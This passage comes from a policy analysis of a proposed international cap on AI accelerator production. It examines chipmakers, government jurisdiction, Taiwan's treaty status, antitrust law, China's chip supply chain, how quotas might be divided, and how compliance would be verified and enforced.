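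The smallest dependable group outside China is probably TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which together make nearly all the advanced logic that accelerators need. Rapidus would join them once it has real capacity. The memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could also impose a cap, but designers might get around it with chips that use other memory. Including both groups would take five firms, since Samsung belongs to each, and would make the cap much harder to break. ASML would be a useful sixth, to stop capacity from growing during the cap.

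### Which governments have power over them

The United States has the most legal power over chipmakers abroad. Under its foreign direct product rules, a chip made in another country can fall under American export law if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment, and every leading fab uses some. In May 2020 the government applied such a rule to chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries that September, although Huawei was one of its largest customers and had provided about 14 per cent of its revenue in 2019.

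A production cap would go beyond existing export rules, which govern where goods go and who uses them but do not give officials a general power to limit how many accelerators TSMC makes for a data centre in Virginia. This gap is large because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Congress would probably have to pass a law that capped domestic sales or gave an agency the power to do so. That law could apply directly to Nvidia, Intel and Micron. For TSMC and Samsung, the US government could also threaten to withhold American machines and design software, but it would have to be willing to disrupt the supply of ordinary chips.

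The Netherlands can block new capacity. ASML assembles its EUV machines in Veldhoven, and a machine bound for Taiwan, South Korea or the United States has to leave the European Union, where Dutch export controls apply. The Dutch government has not let ASML send an EUV machine to China since 2019, and it could require licences for sales to everyone else and for spare parts. The United States also has influence, because the machines' light sources come from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego. Germany would find it harder to use export licences against Zeiss, since goods sent to the Netherlands stay inside the EU and normally don't need a licence.

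Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have jurisdiction over the plants themselves. Taiwan's government also owns about 6 per cent of TSMC. South Korea already controls exports of important memory technology, but it would probably need new legislation to limit what Samsung and SK Hynix make for all customers, and Taiwan would probably need new legislation to limit production too. Japan's power is greatest over materials and equipment. In 2019 it tightened licensing for three chipmaking materials sold to South Korea, including a type of light-sensitive wafer coating. Korean chipmakers kept their plants running with existing stocks and other suppliers, which suggests that restricting materials would be slower and less certain to work than ordering plants to limit production.

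The governments of the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could therefore bind all five of the main logic and memory chip makers. China's agreement would matter politically and for its own fabs, but TSMC and Samsung could comply without it.

### Taiwan outside the treaty

Taiwan would be essential to the cap but could hardly sign a treaty led by the United States and China, because Beijing claims the island as its territory and opposes its membership of international bodies as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. It could similarly declare that it accepts the AI limits and open its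 fabs to routine and surprise inspections.

The precedent shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan while its legal status remains unsettled. It also shows Washington's influence there. In 1988, American officials suspected Taiwan of working on a nuclear weapon and pressed it to shut down a research reactor. But the reactor contributed little to Taiwan's economy, whereas TSMC is its most valuable company. Many Taiwanese also believe that the world's dependence on the island's chips helps deter a Chinese attack. They might want firm security guarantees before they let other governments reduce that dependence.

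The draft treaty would need an explicit exception for this arrangement. It lets only parties own or operate AI chips and the plants that make them, and only under international supervision. Non-parties normally could not buy chipmaking equipment either. Read literally, these rules would cut off Taiwan, which makes most of the world's accelerators. As a non-party, Taiwan would also have no vote on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could lower TSMC's quota without Taiwan's consent. A separate agreement could give Taiwan a right to be consulted and a guaranteed minimum quota. Without some such protection, Taiwan would have no say in the treaty but would bear much of its burden.

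### What the firms could do without governments

TSMC could decide on its own to cap accelerator output. It already chooses which orders to accept, even from Nvidia. A company limiting its own sales usually raises fewer legal problems than several companies doing so together, although competition law in the EU and elsewhere places extra duties on dominant firms. TSMC's shareholders would object, and customers would start preparing to move to Samsung or Intel. A voluntary cap could give governments some time to negotiate, but TSMC would probably have little reason to keep it in place for years.

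The legal trouble would begin when TSMC asked Samsung and Intel to do the same. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett consider an agreement among AI developers to stop work when one of them finds a dangerous capability. They warn that it could violate Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Chipmakers would be in a worse position because Article 101(1) specifically lists limits on production among the practices it bans. American courts generally treat agreements between competitors to cut output as illegal, whatever their purpose.

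Regulators would have reason to be suspicious. An output cut raises prices, so the companies could profit from an agreement they presented as a safety measure. Two of the memory makers, Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix), also pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices and agreed to pay fines of $300 million and $185 million. Micron had taken part too but avoided a fine by cooperating with investigators.

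Alaga and Schuett suggest that AI developers could make independent commitments, or that each could sign a contract with the same outside auditor, who would tell the others when a model failed a test. Independent commitments might work for chipmakers if each really decided alone. An auditor would help less, because a body that told competing companies how much to produce would be acting as a cartel manager. Alaga and Schuett also mention that governments have granted antitrust exemptions in other industries for matters of public importance. An exemption would be a much safer basis for a joint cap.

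A government order would be safer still. In 1981 Japan limited its carmakers' exports to the United States, and the American attorney general advised that companies following their government's instructions would not be breaking antitrust law. The US Defense Production Act also lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. That legal defence would not protect Samsung or TSMC from regulators in Europe or Asia, so a private agreement would need matching exemptions in several places. By the time governments had arranged those, they could probably have ordered the cap themselves.

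## Bringing in China's chip industry

The United States, Taiwan and South Korea could order nearly every maker of leading accelerators to limit production, but their orders would not bind the Chinese companies that supply China's own market. Those companies make few accelerators by world standards. If they kept expanding outside a cap, however, they could eventually make it ineffective. How soon that could happen depends mostly on their supply of memory chips.

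### China's supply chain in late 2026

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about four-fifths of the AI computing capacity that China makes itself. Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at half the speed of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips.

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the processors with older deep-ultraviolet machines instead of EUV machines, exposing the same layer several times. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade, because China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV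 machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

SMIC is behind in quality, but it has plenty of capacity for Huawei's present needs. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. About 145 Ascend 950 dies fit on a wafer, and each chip needs two. If half the dies work, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 30,000 wafers, or about two weeks of SMIC's 2026 capacity.

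The tightest constraint is HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, broken down by type of memory, shows how the company has coped with this constraint. The H100-equivalent figures for each chip are approximate.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory of the kind used in phones, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
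| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

More than 40% of this capacity depends on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The 950PR doesn't need foreign HBM, but it reads its memory at only 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing prompts. Like training, this depends mostly on arithmetic, so the chip could add to the overhang.

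The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the supplier of the HBM it was shipping. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Prices also suggest a shortage. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000. An Nvidia B300 costs roughly $40,000 and does nearly seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the 950DT.

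CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. According to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI, it will be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even the 2028 figure would be only two-thirds of SK Hynix's capacity in late 2025, and SK Hynix's memory is about two generations ahead. MERICS's *AI chip developed by Cambricon* reports that Chinese memory makers are looking into replacing HBM with large quantities of ordinary DDR5.

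### What export controls slowed and what they encouraged

American export controls on chipmaking equipment and memory have probably slowed China more than any others imposed since October 2022. Without EUV machines, SMIC cannot match TSMC's transistor density, and without enough HBM, Huawei cannot use most of the processors SMIC could make. This limits the computing capacity of China's data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's large site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

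Controls on finished chips have had more mixed effects, because they also gave Huawei a protected market. Bernstein analysts cited by Tom's Hardware expect Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent in the coming years. They attribute this partly to the American restrictions and partly to Chinese pressure on companies to buy domestic chips. More customers should eventually help Huawei improve its software, which is a serious weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

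The controls also encouraged evasion and hoarding. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the memory control took effect, and that Huawei bought about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company. Smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Chinese chipmakers also bought foreign machines while they could, spending about $38 billion with the five largest suppliers in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022.

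It is harder to tell how much the controls strengthened China's wish to make its own chips, which was already official policy by 2015. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China would pursue chip independence no matter how many chips Nvidia sold it. The paper is probably right about the goal but less likely to be right about the pace, since Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than a year of China's own chip production could until 2028 or 2029. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can slow and disrupt China's efforts but not stop them.

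### A cap without China

If Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and that is four-fifths of the Chinese total, China makes about 1.1 million. The world makes a little over 30 million, so China's share is between 3 and 4 per cent, or between 5 and 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei. China owns a larger share than it makes, with about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity ending up there since 2022, compared with 72 per cent in the United States.

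Suppose a cap began at the end of 2026, with a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents. The capped countries would own about 45 million, and replacing a tenth each year would take 4.5 million. The time China would need to match their output is

years = log(capped output ÷ China's output) ÷ log(China's yearly growth factor)

China's growth rate is uncertain. Huawei's 2026 output is about 1.7 times its annualized output from the last quarter of 2025, which was about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips nearly doubled over the same period, but many of the new ones have less computing power.

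| Rule in the capped countries | Their yearly output | Years to match it at 1.7× growth | Years to match it at 2× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement quota | 4.5 million | 2.7 | 2 |
| Output frozen at the 2026 level | 29 million | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| No cap, 2.5-fold growth a year | Rising | Never | Never |

China would take longer to match the capped countries' stock of chips. If a tenth of China's chips also failed each year, its stock would reach 45 million in 2031 or 2032.

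Growth is unlikely to be this smooth. Epoch AI expects Huawei could make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM, hardly more than in 2026. But in an optimistic case, where China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. China would then pass a replacement quota during 2029, at about the same time as in the 1.7-fold case. A cap without China could therefore work fairly well for two years and then quickly fail.

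Smuggled memory could shorten that period. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM in 2028, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents that year, more than twice the capped countries' quota. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. But its analysis assumes that Nvidia and other designers are still competing for every stack of HBM. Under a replacement quota, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would lose most of their HBM customers and have idle production lines, so enforcing the HBM control would matter more than it does now.

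Leaving China out of the production cap would also put the training pause itself at risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused frontier training alone, the nearest Chinese developer would catch up with the American frontier in about six months. China already has enough chips for many large training runs. A cap that excluded China would make sense only for a short period of negotiation, or if China had agreed to stop frontier training but not to limit production.

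### Dividing a joint cap

If China joined, the two sides would have to agree on each side's share of the world replacement quota. The table shows three ways to divide a quota of 5 million H100-equivalents a year, plus a formula that lets China catch up. It assumes that China starts with 5 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of all chips fail each year, and Chinese output doubles annually until it reaches the quota.

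| Formula | China's yearly quota | Other countries' yearly quota | China's stock after ten years | Other countries' stock after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 18 million | 32 million |
| Proportional to 2026 output | 0.2 million | 4.8 million | 3 million | 47 million |
| Proportional to 2026 stock | 0.5 million | 4.5 million | 5 million | 45 million |
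| Catch-up | Up to 4.5 million | 4.5 million | 30 million | 45 million |

Equal caps would give China formal equality and let it more than double its output. The other countries would have to cut theirs by over 90 per cent and could replace only slightly more than half of their failed chips. Within ten years, their advantage over China would shrink from 9:1 to less than 2:1. American negotiators would probably see this as giving away most of their lead, and American allies would have to share a quota no larger than China's.

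Dividing a production cap in proportion to current output would be very bad for China. China has a tenth of the world's stock of AI chips but makes less than a twenty-fifth of the output, because it imported or smuggled so many of its chips. Its quota would be too small to replace the chips that fail, and its stock would shrink by two-fifths. Dividing the cap in proportion to stock would avoid this and keep the present nine-to-one ratio between the rest of the world's stock and China's, though China would still have to cut its production by more than half.

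China would have to concede the least under the catch-up formula, but the formula would let the world's stock grow by half in ten years, adding to the overhang that the cap was meant to prevent. Governments could keep the total fixed by lowering everyone else's quota as China's rose, but the formula would then be nearly as unfavorable to the United States as equal caps.

Earlier treaties contain both kinds of bargain. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries, including China, money for the transition and ten extra years to complete it. That arrangement lasted, but the chemicals had substitutes and made no country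 stronger than its rivals.

A stock-based formula seems the easiest starting point, because it changes the balance least. China would probably want something in return, such as legal access to foreign chips in monitored data centres or a share that rose slowly over time. If the quota covered only manufacturing and members could trade chips, China could also buy some of the other countries' output, so its stock would depend on what they were willing to sell.

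### Does a freeze suit the side that is behind?

Some advocates of a production halt think China would welcome one because it would stop the gap with the United States from growing. Forecasts for the next two years support this view. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, while Huawei's stays around 1 million. Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would also grow, from 2.7-fold to ninefold. By 2028 China would be better off under any of the four formulas than with no limit, at least if its aim were to stay close to the United States.

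The case weakens over time. Over the same two years, the gap in usable HBM should shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold. In 2030, Huawei plans to release the first Ascend chip with two stacked layers of logic, which would partly make up for its lack of EUV. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. A freeze in 2027 would come just before they hope to benefit from their investment, and under the treaty draft it might last for decades.

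China may also care less about the gap than American writers assume. The same essay, drawing mainly on private conversations, reports that most Chinese leaders do not expect superintelligence and plan to win by using slightly weaker models more widely, in factories, robots and weapons. If so, a promise to hold back American training might not matter much to them. A limit on chips could even hurt that strategy, because running models in millions of machines takes many chips.

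A freeze that only set a quota on output would not end China's drive for self-sufficiency, since China could fill its quota with Chinese chips and keep expanding its production of ordinary memory. The draft's restrictions on chip research would be much harder for Beijing to accept, because they would stop work on EUV and stacked logic while TSMC had 2-nanometre production and SMIC did not. China would then depend permanently on foreign fabs for the best processors in both its phones and its data centres.

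Governments could soften this by setting one worldwide limit on process nodes and letting SMIC improve until it reached the limit. China would gain the most, while TSMC, Samsung and Intel would give up future improvements. But this would create a second complete supply chain for advanced chips, which would make any later breach by China more dangerous and give inspectors more to monitor.

A freeze of two or three years would therefore do China little harm and would spare it the period in which it expects to fall furthest behind. But an indefinite freeze would make a temporary disadvantage permanent, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for an end date or for shares that change over time.

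### What Chinese leaders and scholars have said

Chinese leaders talk about both the dangers of AI and independence in chips, sometimes on the same occasion. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping warned of unprecedented risks from AI and also called for a system of hardware and software under China's full control. Two months earlier, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chipmaking. CSIS treats this remark as a sign of renewed optimism, though Ren had an obvious interest in reassuring the government.

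China's official proposals favour international rules on AI but oppose limits that would leave China behind. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports testing and risk assessment, and criticises countries that use technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. This criticism is aimed at American export controls. China could still agree to a joint cap, but the wording suggests it would demand the removal of at least some of those controls in return.

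Some Chinese scientists have gone further. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has strong public support. Both work at Tsinghua University and are influential, but they were not speaking for the government, and the statement does not mention chip production.

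Talks between the United States and China have so far produced no limit on training or chips, and neither government is known to have proposed a production cap to the other. They held a formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but the United States did not follow up. When officials discussed AI again in July 2026, they reportedly disagreed about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported that the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique.

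Relations have since become more difficult. In November, the American government and AI companies acted simultaneously against smuggled chips, Chinese use of rented chips abroad, and distillation (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes competing pressures on American policy to make deals with China and to enforce controls strictly, and considers a middle course most likely. Tighter controls might give Washington more to offer in a negotiation, but they also give Beijing more reason to suspect that a cap is another way to hold China back.

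### Why equipment sales would need both powers' consent

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. In return, the United States and China would have equal power over the trade in chipmaking equipment. Sales between member states would need the Executive Council's consensus, so either country could block a sale.

This would mostly preserve the United States' current position. China already cannot buy EUV machines, and under the draft Washington could refuse its consent to such sales for as long as the agreement lasted. China would gain the power to block ASML's sales of EUV machines to the United States or South Korea, which it cannot do today. Sales to Taiwan would depend on the special arrangement for the island. China could therefore stop its rivals from building up capacity during a pause, which may be worth more to it than a slightly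 larger quota.

The rule applies to trade, so it would not cover equipment that stays inside one country. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, could still sell machines to SMIC, and Applied Materials could still supply Intel's American fabs. China makes few of the most advanced machines and the United States makes many, but neither can build an EUV scanner alone. A cap on domestic installations would close this gap in coverage and be fairer than the trade rule.

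Negotiators would also need to decide whether spare parts and service require consensus too. If they did, either power could gradually shut down fabs in the other's territory or in a third country by refusing every request. China would be more exposed because its fabs rely heavily on American, Dutch and Japanese tools. The agreement could approve routine parts automatically for declared fabs and keep the veto for new machines. This would limit expansion without putting existing production at risk in every dispute.

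## Verifying and enforcing the limits

The United States and China would accept a joint cap only if each could check the other's factories. New production is probably the easiest part of an agreement to check. Barnett considers it much easier to track new AI chips than to find the ones companies have already sold, because so few factories make AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspecting chip factories with cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews as highly feasible within a year. It is less clear how accurate the counts would have to be, or whether other governments could act in time after finding a violation.

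Governments could begin preparing before they have a treaty. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

### Counting chips from the wafer to the data centre

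Governments would first declare every plant that makes processors or HBM for AI chips, or that packages them. Inspectors would then check that the counts at each stage agreed:

wafers started × dies per wafer × yield = finished chips

Yield is the share of chips that work. For an accelerator with two dies, such as Nvidia's B300, inspectors would also divide by two and allow for losses in packaging. Suppose a cap allowed 10 million H100-equivalents a year, twice the replacement quota for today's stock, and manufacturers used all of it for B300s. If 60 dies fit on a wafer, 70 per cent of them work and 95 per cent of packages survive assembly, the yearly counts would be roughly as follows.

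| What inspectors count | Number a year |
|---|---|
| Logic wafers started | 200,000 |
| Dies on those wafers | 12 million |
| Working dies | 8.4 million |
| Faulty dies to destroy | 3.6 million |
| HBM stacks, eight per package | 34 million |
| Packages assembled | 4.2 million |
| Failed packages to destroy | 0.2 million |
| Finished accelerators | 4 million |

The number of wafers is hard to falsify, because a fab's own systems track each one through hundreds of steps and inspectors could compare those records with deliveries of blank wafers. Inspectors would also have to check that wafers labelled as phone processors actually contain them, which is fairly easy because a wafer holds about 600 phone processors but only 60 B300 dies.

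Yield, the share of dies that work, is the weak point in verifying production because it changes from month to month and manufacturers guard the figures closely. If a plant recorded a yield of 69 per cent when the true figure was 70, its books would omit 120,000 working dies, enough for 57,000 accelerators, or more than 140,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors should therefore count the rejected dies themselves, retest a sample and watch the destruction of the rest. Retesting matters because a die with a few faulty circuits may still work as a slower chip. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would also ban the sale of parts salvaged from discarded AI chips unless the treaty's technical body allowed it.

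Memory and packaging records provide a second check. To hide 40,000 B300s, someone would have to explain 80,000 missing dies and 320,000 missing HBM stacks. The dies and stacks usually come from different companies in different countries, so several companies would have to falsify their records consistently. The check is weaker for Samsung, which can make all the parts itself, and for China, where the government could tell several companies what to record.

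After packaging, inspectors would track each accelerator by its serial number. Under the draft treaty, governments would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Each government would also submit a register of its large clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips at a site rather than every one. If 1 per cent of the registered chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

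Manufacturers would worry that verification could expose their secrets. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommends neutral third-party verifiers and ways to share data without exposing confidential information. The paper is mainly about tampering with chips, but a neutral body could also confirm a plant's output without revealing its yield to competitors.

### What a 1 per cent error amounts to

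One per cent of 10 million H100-equivalents is 100,000. Scher and colleagues' two-year estimate for 16 H100s to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP assumes half their peak 8-bit speed. At that speed, 100,000 would need

2 years × 16 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 2.8 hours

Greater accuracy would not solve this problem, because even an error of one part in 10,000 would leave 1,000 H100-equivalents uncounted, which could reach the limit in 12 days.

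But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is not necessarily dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect danger with current algorithms, and DeepSeek trained V3 with three times as much compute. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. The 100,000 missing chips would take about four months to reach that threshold, which would give other governments some time to find them. The missing chips could also accumulate to nearly a million after ten years if few failed.

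Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them one by one. Plutonium in solution has to be measured, and measurements are never exact. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers 8 kilograms enough for a bomb. A persistent gap of 1 per cent in the count of finished accelerators would suggest theft or false records, and inspectors should investigate much smaller gaps.

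### Lessons from missiles and nuclear material

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of former missile plants for up to 13 years. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, but they could not enter the plant. This worked because missiles are large, whereas one lorry can carry thousands of accelerators, and an X-ray would not easily distinguish them from other electronics. Inspectors of chip plants would therefore have to go inside.

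Nuclear safeguards are a closer model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check these declarations through on-site measurements and surveillance. The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Far fewer plants make AI chips, so a similar system for them would be much smaller.

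Safeguards at declared sites did not stop Iraq from running a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a stronger protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material. The AI draft would similarly allow challenge inspections of suspected sites. The government concerned would have to grant access within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 inspections a year.

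Under the draft, every challenge inspection would need the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, since an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it, but no state had requested a challenge inspection under it by 2025. Unless negotiators changed the draft's voting rule, each power would have to rely mainly on its own satellites, spies and informants to find undeclared sites in the other's territory. The draft would forbid governments to interfere with satellite monitoring and require them to protect whistleblowers.

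The American chip-sale rules of January 2026 rely more on companies than on government inspectors. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chipmakers must verify their customers' identities, show that those customers verify the identities of their own customers, and certify the physical security of the places where the chips end up. A production cap could use the same checks for its register. But the rules apply to particular sales, so they do not show whether a plant has made more chips than it reported.

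### Breakout time

Breakout time, the time a defector needs to reach a prohibited capability, gives a rough test of how much enforcement is enough:

time to detect the breach + time to stop it < breakout time

The minimum time for the training run alone is the required FLOP divided by the combined speed of the available chips. The table uses the same optimistic assumption as before, that chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed. It leaves out time for preparation, experiments and failed runs. The chip stocks for China and the United States are their approximate shares of 50 million H100-equivalents.

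| H100-equivalents available | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 years | 32 years | Centuries |
| 100,000 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 500,000 | 3 weeks | 8 months | 6 years |
| 5 million (China's stock) | 2 days | 3 weeks | 8 months |
| 36 million (American stock) | 8 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

**Hidden chips.** A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the treaty draft, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. These might include chips hidden before the agreement and pooled gaming cards. The researcher expects inspectors to track nearly all new production, so the hidden stock would shrink as chips failed.

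That guess may be too low. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling into China by the end of 2025 is already higher, and documented cases alone account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the 20 million H100-equivalents then in the world had no traceable owner, and the world's stock has more than doubled since. But governments can demand sales and bank records that outside researchers cannot see, and many of the smuggled chips probably belong to companies that Beijing could order to declare them. A few hundred thousand hidden chips seems plausible if both governments cooperate, and considerably more if either doesn't.

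Satellites can reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but smaller ones are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with as many as 100,000 if the owner is actively hiding them. According to the table, a site that size would need four months for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP and three years for one of 10²⁸.

**The permitted stock.** A state that openly broke the agreement could also use its declared chips, of which it has far more. China could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in about three weeks with its present stock, and the United States could do so in three days with its own. A cap on new production would not lengthen these breakout times, but it would keep them from getting shorter. If China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year during a three-year pause, the time it needed for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would fall from eight months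 to about two weeks. Under a replacement quota, it would remain eight months as long as algorithms did not improve.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Some advocates of an AI pause would set a similar target of two or three years, so that a year might remain even if the estimate were badly wrong. To keep a state two years away from a 10²⁸ FLOP training run, governments would have to limit the chips it could quickly seize to about 160,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 3 per cent of China's stock and less than 0.5 per cent of America's.

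Governments could reach such a target by removing most of the chips. MIRI's estimate of a decade or more applies if they also decommission the factories, because a defector would first have to rebuild the supply chain, which would be slow and conspicuous. A less destructive option is to make declared chips harder to seize. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, licences that several governments would have to renew, and data centres in third countries. If these measures worked, governments could keep most of the chips and still have a long breakout time, but current hardware is not secure enough for governments to rely on them.

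### Secret fabs and diverted wafers

A state might also make chips in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fab that could make frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to keep secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says a secret supply chain would be very difficult to build, and suggests that international rules and whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect one. Thousands of builders, technicians and suppliers would know about a secret fab. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes monitoring industrial construction for new fabs and restricting the equipment and materials they need.

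This is most convincing for fabs that use EUV machines, since ASML knows where it has installed them. The older machines that SMIC uses are much more common and harder to track. A secret fab using them would still need clean rooms, a large power supply, and access to packaging and memory.

Diverting wafers from a declared plant would be easier than building a secret one. A thousand wafers a month would be less than 2 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity, but at the yields assumed for Huawei's Ascend 950, they could supply processors for more than 200,000 H100-equivalents a year. Inspectors would therefore probably achieve more by counting wafers carefully at declared plants than by searching for secret ones, though they should do both. If better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, a small, less advanced fab could become a greater threat. Koopmanschap and Barten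 expect hidden data centres to become a problem first, because they are smaller and easier to conceal than fabs.

### Penalties

Most breaches of a production cap would be too small or ambiguous to justify force. The draft would give an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

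Withholding parts, materials and service would be a suitable response to a violation at a chip factory, because the factory's output would fall as its equipment broke down. The decline could take months, but turning a new wafer into a finished accelerator also takes months. The same measure would do almost nothing to stop a prohibited training run that a state had started on chips it already owned.

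For those cases the draft allows "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks and chip seizures to military strikes. Governments would normally first have to try trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council, except in an emergency. Any use of force would have to be proportionate and end once the threat was gone, and the draft prohibits permanent occupation.

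The Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could each veto these penalties against themselves. The draft would still allow any member to take Protective Actions on its own and have the Council review them afterwards. But an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat might not be credible. A more credible penalty is that the other side would stop observing the cap too. That might deter a government that values the agreement, but not one that expects to win the resulting race.

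Past cases are not very encouraging. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 agreement, but it later broke down, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept its programme despite the sanctions that followed. The AI draft would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government determined to build superintelligence would probably refuse, so the other members would need to decide in advance how to respond.

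### The surveillance objection

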